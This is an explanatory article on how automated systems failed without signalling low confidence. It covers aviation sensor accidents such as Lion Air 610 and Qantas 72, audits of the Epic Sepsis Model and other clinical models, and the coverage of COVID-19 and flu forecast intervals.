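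Several well-documented accidents involve the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Airliners measure the angle with small vanes on the fuselage that turn to follow the airflow.

### One vane on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months after a vane on each gave false readings. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

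Both aircraft had a new function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot is flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack exceeds a threshold, MCAS moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down. A vane on each side of the aircraft measures the angle of attack. But on any one flight, MCAS ran in only one of the two flight control computers, and that computer read only the vane on its own side.

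Mechanics had replaced the left vane on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash. The replacement had an error of 21°, which the installation test did not reveal, according to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The aircraft's electronics would have discarded the reading if they had found a fault in the sensor's circuits, but the circuits evidently worked. The left and right readings differed by about 21° from 80 knots on the runway until the end of the recording. At one point the left vane gave 18° and the right −3°.

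Boeing had specified an alert for this situation, AOA DISAGREE, which was supposed to appear if the two values differed by 10° or more for 10 seconds in flight. However, the software showed the alert only on aircraft with a separate angle-of-attack display, an option that about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air had not, so its pilots saw no alert. Boeing had discovered the mistake in 2017, concluded that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

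The difference between the vanes appeared 137 seconds before the first automatic nose-down command. The alert worked only in the air, so it would have come later, but it could still have appeared 103 seconds before that command. There was still time to act after the first command. Between about five and nine minutes after take-off, MCAS activated 17 times, and the crew brought the nose back up each time.

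It is less clear whether the missing alert would have helped the pilots. Boeing's procedure for it prescribed no action. The crew were already getting messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the control column was vibrating to warn of an imminent stall. When the captain called for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, the first officer took more than a minute to find it and start reading. KNKT lists the multiple alerts among the causes of the crew's difficulties, and another alert might have added to those difficulties.

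The AOA DISAGREE alert would have been more useful to the mechanics. On the previous flight, the same vane had set off MCAS, and that crew had stopped it by switching off the electric trim. When they reported the aircraft's problems, they did not mention this or the vibrating column, and they had no alert to report. According to KNKT, only the maintenance tasks for that alert could have fixed the fault. The mechanics had a whole night to find the fault, but no message pointed them to the vane.

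The most reliable response would have been to keep MCAS off automatically whenever the vanes disagreed, because this would not have depended on the crew having time to diagnose the fault. It would also have had little downside, since Boeing intended MCAS only for unusual manoeuvres. The aircraft's display computers already compared readings from the two sides, but nothing connected the disagreement to MCAS, just as nothing in Uber's car connected the changing labels to the component that was about to act.

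On Ethiopian 302, the two vanes' readings diverged ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose for take-off, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The flaps were still out, so the disagreement almost certainly began before MCAS could act. These pilots had no AOA DISAGREE alert either, according to AirInsight's account of the final report. But the aircraft did detect a related fault. Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that the heating panel showed a failure of the left vane at the moment its reading jumped.

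Ethiopian investigators blamed the false readings on the vane's heater, while the NTSB concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. A check that compares the vanes would have detected the fault under either explanation. It would also have detected the built-in error in the other aircraft's vane, without needing a list of possible causes.

### A height of minus eight feet

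Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed while approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, after its automation acted on a physically impossible height reading. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, and a pressure altimeter, which works out altitude from air pressure. As the aircraft passed 1,950 feet, the left radio altimeter's reading jumped to −8 feet, according to a statement by the Dutch Safety Board. The right radio altimeter and the pressure altimeter still gave correct values.

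The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left reading and reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). Meanwhile, the autopilot raised the nose to keep the aircraft on its descent path, so the aircraft slowed down. It crashed short of the runway, killing nine people.

In a human factors report on the crash, Dekker (2023) found that the cockpit had no flag, warning or light for the faulty reading. The crew had noticed problems with the left altimeter earlier in the descent, but no display clearly showed that the autothrottle had begun to land the aircraft. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, air traffic control had also brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway. A fast descent needs little thrust, so idling engines may have looked normal at first. The Foundation also says the crew neglected or dismissed signs that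 they should abandon the landing.

The software could have detected the error without a second altimeter. The aircraft had descended at about 1,400 feet per minute earlier in the approach, and at that rate it would need 84 seconds to lose 1,958 feet. A sudden change in a radio altimeter's reading can be correct, for instance when an aircraft crosses a cliff, but then both altimeters should show it. A difference of nearly 2,000 feet between them is therefore far outside normal variation.

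The lead time was probably between one and two minutes. On a typical three-degree approach at 144 knots, an aircraft descends about 760 feet per minute, so it takes nearly two minutes to get from 1,950 to 500 feet. At 1,400 feet per minute, the same descent takes about one minute. If 500 feet is the last height at which adding thrust would comfortably have saved the aircraft, even a slow crew had time to respond.

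The software could not have identified the faulty radio altimeter by comparing only the two radio altimeters. It could have checked both against the pressure altimeter, or disconnected the autothrottle and alerted the pilots. Disconnecting has its own risks. In 2009, the crew of Air France 447 lost control after unreliable airspeed readings caused their autopilot to disconnect, as designed. But pilots who knew that the autothrottle was off would at least have had a reason to watch their speed.

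### How spikes passed the filter on Qantas 72

Neither MCAS nor the Turkish autothrottle checked its sensor against another before acting. The Airbus A330 flying as Qantas 72 off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 compared three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second, but its computers still pushed the nose down twice without reason. The first dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

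Three identical units supplied the flight control computers with data. One of them began to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because it put the label of one quantity on the value of another. The unit marked the angle-of-attack spikes as valid.

The computers normally calculated the angle of attack by averaging the values from sensors 1 and 2. They also compared all three sensors' values with the median. If a value stayed too far from the median for more than one second, the computers stopped using air data from the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight. To deal with shorter errors, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds as soon as the value from sensor 1 or 2 moved too far from the median.

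These defences worked against a single spike, a steady drift or a lasting jump, but not against two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with the following sequence:

1. The value from sensor 1 spiked, so the computers held the last good average, 2.3°, for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended in under a second, too soon for the computers to reject the unit.
3. After 1.2 seconds, the computers took a fresh average without first comparing the three values again or limiting the size of the change. A second spike was present at that moment, so they averaged 50.6° with 2.3° and got about 26°.
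4. This looked like an imminent stall, and the computers moved the elevators 10° to push the nose down.
5. The second spike ended about 0.4 seconds later. A limit on how fast the average could change, which was there to keep out sudden errors, now slowed its return to the true value. For about 1.8 seconds in all, the pilots' controls had no influence on the aircraft's pitch.

If the computers had used the median, the result would have stayed near 2.3° throughout. Airbus had avoided the median because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote a more accurate sensor on the left. The design Airbus chose guarded against this but could let through an error from a single sensor.

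Signs of trouble appeared when the spikes began, 121 seconds before the first dive. The faulty unit flagged its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid but continued to mark its angle-of-attack values as valid. Within seconds, the two healthy units recorded that some of the faulty unit's air data was not arriving at the proper rate. The autopilot disconnected because the units' data disagreed.

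It was harder for the crew to know what to do. The aircraft displayed 22 fault messages over the rest of the flight, several of them about equipment that was working, such as the GPS receivers. The message that the unit's air data was faulty did not appear until half an hour after the first dive, and it came from a different unit.

But a useful response was possible without a diagnosis. The computers could have stopped using all data from a unit that had flagged some of its own output as invalid, since two healthy units remained. A call to fasten seat belts would also have helped. At least 60 seated passengers had theirs undone, and the ATSB found that injuries were substantially more common and more severe among people who were not strapped in.

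The aircraft had another cross-check inside each computer, where two channels did the same calculation separately. They sampled the data at slightly different times, so the spikes gave them different results. About two seconds into the first dive, this disagreement made the computer controlling the elevators hand control to another. Switching computers can protect against a fault in one of them, but the replacement used the same algorithm, with the same gap in its specification, and more spikes caused the second dive less than three minutes later.

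The ATSB also gives the kind of rates missing for the car crashes. This type of unit had produced such spikes on three known occasions in over 128 million hours of operation, and one of them led to a dive. An alarm for this exact pattern would therefore have given two false alarms and one correct one. But nobody had known to look for the pattern, and an alarm for any disagreement between units would have gone off more often.

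### When two wrong sensors agree

While developing the A330, Airbus considered the case where two angle-of-attack values were wrong by similar amounts, which would make the computers reject the correct one. According to the ATSB, the company judged a simultaneous failure "extremely improbable". Seven weeks after the Qantas dives, two sensors failed together on a smaller Airbus.

XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an A320, took off from Perpignan in France on 27 November 2008 for a check flight before the airline was due to return the aircraft to its owner. Water had entered two of its three angle-of-attack sensors during preparation for repainting. While the aircraft was in level flight at about 32,000 feet, both sensors stuck in position for the rest of the flight, according to *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008).

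Later, the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to test its behaviour at low speed. The accident summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that ice in the two sensors had made the stall protection inoperative. The crew kept slowing the aircraft until it stalled, and then lost control.

Suppose two of an aircraft's three angle-of-attack vanes freeze at 4° in cruise, and the true angle later rises to 12° as the aircraft slows. The readings are then 4°, 4° and 12°. The median is 4°, so a voting system treats the only working sensor as faulty. Agreement between sensors can therefore mislead, and it is most harmful when software uses it to discard the correct reading.

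Agreement between sensors is strong evidence only if they fail independently. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, a pair will fail together on one flight in ten billion. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that also disables the other sensor, such as careless washing, the pair will fail together on about one flight in 100 million, a hundred times as often.

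Two checks could have detected the frozen vanes even though their readings agreed. The angle of attack changes with speed, so a vane that stays still while an aircraft slows down is suspicious even if its neighbour gives the same reading. Software can also estimate the angle from other instruments, because in steady, wings-level flight it is roughly the difference between the direction the nose points and the direction the aircraft is moving. The vanes froze in cruise, before the return to Perpignan, so either check would probably have given at least ten minutes' warning. However, both are reconstructions after the fact and would need testing on uneventful flights.

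The disagreement with the third vane was also a usable warning, provided that the response did not depend on which vane was right. At the invented failure rates, about a thousand alerts would be caused by a single bad sensor for every one caused by a frozen pair. These alerts might be a nuisance on ordinary flights, where voting handles a single bad sensor well. But on a flight that includes a deliberate approach to a stall, any disagreement is enough reason to cancel the test.

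### Design faults or failures of confidence?

An engineer could object that all these accidents came from design faults and have little to do with confidence. MCAS read a single vane because Boeing designed it that way, and the computers on Qantas 72 followed their specification. Better designs could have prevented both accidents without any measure of uncertainty. Airbus solved its problem this way. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) describes a redesigned algorithm that incorrect data from any one unit cannot affect.

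The objection is correct about how to fix a known fault. But the faults were in the rules for deciding which data to use, and those rules in effect rate confidence in the data. A flag that marks a false reading as valid is an overconfident rating, even if the only other possible rating is "invalid".

Engineers also have to know about a fault before they can design a fix. Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s did not find the gap in the algorithm, and the manufacturer of the sensor unit had not foreseen that the unit could produce such spikes. Comparing sensors is useful because it can reveal faults that nobody predicted.

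The objection is strongest for MCAS and the Turkish Airlines autothrottle. Neither system produced a confidence estimate, so better calibration could not have made it stop. Each needed an external trigger, such as a comparison with the other sensor.

None of the flights fits the verdict "neither". This is partly because airliners carry duplicate sensors and detailed recorders, so a wrong reading can often be compared with a correct one. Systems with a single source of data may leave no such evidence. The lead times in the table are minimums or estimates, since the last moment at which action would have helped is rarely certain.

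| Flight | Internal validity signal | Disagreement available on board | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | No fault that stopped MCAS from using the vane | About 21° between the two vanes | At least 137 seconds, plus the night before | Detectable novelty |
| Ethiopian 302 | Heater fault shown for the left vane, but MCAS still used its reading | Vanes diverged 10 seconds after the nose lifted | Exact figure unknown; began before MCAS could act | Detectable novelty |
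| Turkish 1951 | No warning | Left radio altimeter at −8 feet; right one and pressure altimeter correct | About one to two minutes | Detectable novelty |
| Qantas 72 | Inertial data flagged invalid, angle-of-attack spikes marked valid | One unit against two healthy ones | 121 seconds | Detectable novelty, with a partial internal warning |
| XL Airways 888T | Unknown | One working vane against two frozen ones | Probably ten minutes or more | Detectable novelty, but majority voting would hide it |

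## What audits of deployed clinical models show

When a model that predicts illness misses a patient's infection, there is usually no public account of what it computed hour by hour. Researchers instead audit *retrospective cohorts*. They take everyone admitted during some period, retrieve the scores the model gave, and compare them with what happened to the patients. Such an audit rarely explains an individual death, but it covers uneventful cases as well as failures, so it provides the false-alarm rates that are missing for the car crashes.

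Several audits examined the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts *sepsis*, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and can kill. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 minutes. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

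*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). The other 6,128 alerts were false alarms, about seven for each case caught, and they occurred in 17% of the stays without sepsis.

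The researchers also measured how well the scores ranked patients. When one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the patient with sepsis had the higher score 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. This measure is called the area under the curve (AUC) and is usually written as a decimal, here 0.63. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

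An alert is also of little use if staff already have the information. Only 183 of the 843 patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in good time. One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, which leaves very little lead time. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of about 77,000 adults that found a similar mismatch between when the model received information and when clinicians needed a prediction.

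Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better. But a higher threshold would miss at least as many cases. The definition of sepsis is also disputed. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

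### Why a low score is not low confidence

The 1,709 missed patients had scores below the alert threshold. A low score, such as 2%, is a confident prediction that the patient will not develop sepsis. A hospital that told staff to step in whenever a prediction was uncertain would have had no reason to look at these patients.

The score also cannot show how much information the model had about a patient. Suppose two patients both get a risk of 7%, the average for the Michigan hospital. The first has had a full set of blood tests, and the results indicate an average risk. The second has just arrived and has had no tests, so the model defaults to the average. More information would probably change the second estimate much more than the first.

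With some ways of handling missing data, an untested patient may look safer than average. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how a model could predict "low risk" because nobody has ordered enough tests. The doctor, reassured by the score, might then put off the tests that would have raised it. The paper presents this as a theoretical risk, not an observed one.

Another possible warning was that the hospital differed from those where Epic had built the model, even though its patients did not look obviously unusual individually. Some differences of this kind are easy to measure. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital knows these rates before it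 installs the model. It can also run the model for a few months without showing clinicians the alerts and compare the scores with outcomes, which would have revealed the missed cases before anyone relied on the model.

### Alerts during the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 changed the patient population at many hospitals at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, with a maximum of one per patient per day. The table shows the average number of alerts per day in each week, totaled across the 24 hospitals.

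| Start of week, in days after first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to a distribution shift that changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever became weaker evidence of bacterial infection once many hospital patients had a viral disease that also caused it.

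This change was visible only across the patient population, because a feverish patient who was breathing fast could get the same high score in April as in January. In the nine weeks up to and including the week of the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. It rose to 10.6% the next week and 15.2% the week after. Someone who charted the weekly share could have had a hint by day 13 and a clear signal by day 20. The chart would have given at most two weeks' warning before Michigan's decision. The number of alerts per day would not have shown the first rise, because it stayed within its earlier range that week as the hospitals emptied.

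This signal is a reconstruction from pooled data, and nine quiet weeks are too few to estimate how often it would give a false alarm, for instance in a bad flu season. The rise in alerts was a good reason to check the model, but it could not establish that the model was wrong. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and a higher share of alerts might have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but one of them chaired the committee that switched the model off, and they give no accuracy figures in their short letter. Even accurate alerts might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had built their response to them around bacterial sepsis.

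This case still counts as detectable novelty, because the arrival of a new disease was widely known. People outside the system triggered the response within weeks. To make this kind of reporting routine, Finlayson and colleagues propose that clinicians report predictions that conflict with their own judgment, while a committee watches for changes in technology, patients and medical practice. Hospitals plan many of these changes themselves, such as new scanners, new diagnostic codes or an update to the record system, so a fixed rule could require a check after each one, with no statistical test needed to trigger it.

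Slower changes may not produce a week that stands out. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model that researchers trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Out of every 100 patients, 11 had sepsis, and the model missed one more of them than it had in the earlier period. It also gave seven more false alarms among the 89 patients without sepsis. A ward would find it very hard to notice one extra missed case in 100 patients.

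### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

An image model can learn which hospital a picture came from instead of what disease it shows. The evidence comes from validation studies on stored images, not from documented harm to patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and found that neural networks varied in how well they worked at other hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues also mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner and the technician who operated it.

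An invented example shows why confidence does not protect against this. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 1% do. It learns only to recognise the hospital, so it gives everyone at A a risk of 30% and everyone at B a risk of 1%. These predictions are perfectly calibrated. The model has a respectable AUC of 0.78 on the combined images, but it cannot tell a sick patient from a healthy one within either hospital. If a third hospital's images resemble those from B, the model will give all its patients a 1% risk, however many have pneumonia.

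COVID-19 made such shortcuts especially likely. Images of the new disease were scarce, and researchers often took them from different sources than the images of people without it. A model could then get the right answer by telling the sources apart, a problem that University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021) calls worst-case confounding. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) traced which features drove the predictions and found that models relied on such confounding factors rather than on signs of disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of models, and performance fell on new datasets.

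How the models learn suggests that they made these errors with high confidence. If a cue separates the training images almost perfectly, training pushes the model towards near-certain answers whenever the cue is present. A novelty detector might recognise that images come from a new hospital, but it would then flag every patient there. Those flags would be a reason to test the model locally, but they wouldn't help decide which patients need a second look.

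DeGrave and colleagues warn that local tests can also miss a shortcut, because it may work just as well at a new hospital and so cause no drop in accuracy. The model would then go wrong only when the cue did not match the disease. There is little evidence that patients were exposed to this risk. DeGrave considered it safe to assume that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", according to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis*, although several hospitals may have installed one of them for research.

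### Testing novelty detection on patient records

A separate measure of uncertainty might identify unfamiliar patients when a risk score does not. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested this in *Trust Issues* with two large sets of US intensive-care records, one from a single Boston hospital and the other from many hospitals. They trained eight kinds of model to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die in hospital. Most did this well, with an AUC of about 0.84. The researchers used another AUC, where 0.5 again means guessing, to measure whether the models' uncertainty was higher for patients unlike those in the training data.

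The first experiment multiplied one randomly chosen value in the records by between 10 and 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. For most models, the AUC for detecting the corrupted records was well below 0.5, which means the models were more confident about those records than about the real ones. The AUC fell further as the values became more extreme.

A logistic model converts its total, *t*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If a patient's total is 0.5, the probability of death is 62%. If a misplaced decimal point multiplies the total by ten, the probability becomes 99.3%. The model's confidence rises with distance from the dividing line (*t* = 0), even if no real patient has been near that point. Neural networks behave similarly, and averaging several of them widens the uncertain zone near the line but is unlikely to remove the confident regions far away.

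The second experiment used real patients. The researchers left a group, such as people with epilepsy, out of the training data and checked whether the models flagged its members as unfamiliar. In the Boston data only newborns stood out, and they differed from the other patients on more measurements than any other group. Two dedicated novelty detectors, which model what normal records look like instead of predicting death, did somewhat better but also missed most groups.

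The models predicted poorly for some of the groups they missed. When emergency admissions were the unfamiliar group, the models did little better than guessing at recognising them as unfamiliar, and the AUC for predicting death fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. According to the paper, the models would "confidently give poor predictions", and a hospital might treat several such patients before anyone noticed.

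In a third experiment, the researchers treated each dataset in turn as unfamiliar to models trained on the other. The two datasets barely overlapped statistically, and the dedicated detectors were the best at telling them apart. But the models predicted death about equally well on both, so an alarm would have correctly flagged unfamiliar data while wrongly implying that the predictions were less reliable. In these experiments, the difference between datasets was easier to detect than emergency admissions, which the models could not recognise, but it harmed predictions less.

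Earlier tests on other kinds of data had suggested that some of these methods perform fairly well under distribution shift. Ulmer and colleagues reply that performing well under a shift does not mean a method can detect it. They tested methods available in 2020 and thought more powerful detectors might do better.

### A sepsis model that can decline to answer

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, runs a novelty detector before it predicts risk (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). The software first compresses a patient's data into a form that depends less on missing values and local practices. It then uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to compare the result with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the patient resembles neither set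 closely enough, the software returns "indeterminate". Otherwise, a network computes the risk.

The researchers trained COMPOSER on some of the records of 515,720 patients from intensive-care units and emergency departments at two medical centres, and tested it on the rest. It withheld a prediction in roughly 20% of the time windows for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. The median share of sepsis patients who never received a prediction was 1.1%, so few cases were missed entirely for this reason.

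In intensive care at the hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. The share of alarms that were genuine was similar (24.3% against 23.0%), so staff would have had fewer alarms to answer but little more reason to believe each one. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of declining to predict.

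Two emergency departments in San Diego later began using COMPOSER. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 17% in relative terms. The result came from a quality-improvement project, so other changes may have contributed. It also reflects the whole system of alerts and responses, so the effect of the "indeterminate" label alone is unknown.

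Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat patients with indeterminate results differently from those with low scores. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that missing data might prompt a request for laboratory tests. They also suggest tracking the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate results and reviewing the model when it rises. This rate would be a drift signal like the one in the pandemic alerts, but would measure unfamiliarity more directly. Their published test of the model over time ended in February 2020, too early to show whether this signal would have worked when COVID-19 arrived.

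The San Diego system has since gained a second form of escalation. When COMPOSER's score falls in a range where alerts are rarely correct, a language model looks for other explanations among 19 conditions, including heart failure and influenza. Unlike the "indeterminate" label, which is for unfamiliar kinds of patients, this step applies when the system is uncertain about a familiar kind.

### The revised Epic model

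Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, based on decision trees, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Michigan had resumed alerts from the first version and used them until it introduced the second. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

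False alarms remain common. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.

The scores also do not carry over between hospitals. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients. At those thresholds, a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Anyone who uses such a score to decide when to call for help has to set the threshold locally and presumably check it again when the patients change.

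The new version includes one form of abstention. Epic recommends disregarding scores from a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count yet, because they vary too much. This fixed rule depends only on the missing test, so it applies even when the score appears confident. At Michigan, however, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so they never had a usable score. At the other three health systems, the share was between 10% and 20%.

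The evaluation counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it could not count cases that nobody treated. The alerts may also have influenced those orders. The evaluation did not measure whether the model saves lives. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

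## How forecasters' stated intervals fared when conditions changed

Forecasts give the cleanest test of stated confidence. A forecaster who publishes a 95% interval states a range, a date and a chance of being right in advance, so the outcome can be checked against the range without reconstructing the confidence from a partial log. Forecasts also come in long series that include uneventful weeks, so the record is not limited to failures.

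*Interval coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the outcome. Suppose a clinic forecasts its number of patients each week for 20 weeks, with a 95% interval each time. In the first week the interval is 80 to 120 and 131 patients come, which is a miss. If 16 of the 20 intervals contain the true number, coverage is 80%. A well-calibrated forecaster with independent errors would have four or more misses in 20 weeks only 1.6% of the time, so the clinic has good reason to doubt its intervals.

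Intervals can achieve high coverage by being too wide to be useful, such as 0 to 10,000 patients. Overall coverage can also be high even when intervals often fail in the weeks that matter most. If all 40 intervals in calm weeks contain the outcome but only five of ten do during an outbreak, overall coverage is still 90%.

Measuring coverage only during the outbreak can also mislead. Even perfectly calibrated 95% intervals miss one time in 20, and the misses will cluster in weeks that surprised everyone. Anyone who picks out those weeks afterwards will find low coverage, much as accident files contain mostly failures. Coverage during a surge therefore has to be read alongside coverage over the whole period.

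### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the Hub in April 2020 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Teams submitted weekly forecasts of deaths, and later of cases, with intervals for one to four weeks ahead. The Hub combined these into an *ensemble* forecast, which the CDC published.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. The ensemble's 95% intervals did fairly well on average, containing the reported number of deaths 90% of the time, while coverage across the models ranged from 31% to 93%. During fast-moving waves, the ensemble's coverage fell below 80% in North Dakota and Florida but reached at least 95% in Louisiana and Michigan, where the intervals were very wide. The forecasts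 tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts and found that coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The researchers identified the growth phases afterwards, so some extra misses were to be expected. But the intervals were also too narrow over the whole period, as no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the outcomes at national, state or county level.

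Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by some weeks, and nearly all the death models used case counts. Case forecasters had no comparable early signal.

The Hub's simplest model shows how much overconfidence contributed. This baseline predicted that cases in the coming weeks would stay at the last week's level, with a range based on past changes. A flat forecast is bound to be wrong when cases are rising or falling quickly, yet the baseline still scored better than most teams in those phases. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its greater uncertainty.

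The teams' intervals did not widen enough to warn anyone, but their recent errors could have served as a warning. The CDC checked coverage as the results came in. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead contained the actual outcome less than 50% of the time across the states and territories. State epidemics rise and fall together, so one such week might be the one in 20 when even good intervals fail, but two or three in a row would be hard to attribute to chance.

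A one-week forecast can be scored after a week, early enough to widen or withdraw forecasts for the rest of a wave that lasts months. The CDC did not stop posting case forecasts until December 2021, 13 months after the low coverage of November 2020 and after repeated failures in later surges. At every horizon in the last set it posted, reported cases were outside the ensemble's 95% intervals in most places.

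One team did adjust to recent errors. Its model, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models, which the team weighted by hand each week based on the previous week's performance. The model's intervals had close to 95% coverage in every phase of the epidemic. However, the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, and Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the model's success came from the weighting, the data or the underlying models.

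According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the ensemble's 95% intervals for influenza hospital admissions in 2022–23 contained the observed value 86% of the time one week ahead and 78% of the time four weeks ahead. Only one model's coverage stayed above 80% during the months when admissions rose quickly and peaked, and that model relied on human judgment.

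### A hundred overestimates at Google

Recent errors can be a warning sign even when forecasts have no stated intervals. Google Flu Trends used the frequency of certain searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC published its own figure, based on reports from doctors, about two weeks later, so Google could check every estimate against it.

Between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 Google's figure was more than double the CDC's.

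A single estimate would not have revealed this, because a figure of 4% looks like an ordinary winter week whether the true share is 4% or 2.5%. The direction of the errors was much more informative. At least 32 of the first 40 estimates were too high, even if all eight weeks without an overestimate fell in that period. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of at least 32 overestimates would be about one in 11,000. Counting overestimates would have given a clear warning by mid-June 2012, eight months before the problem made headlines.

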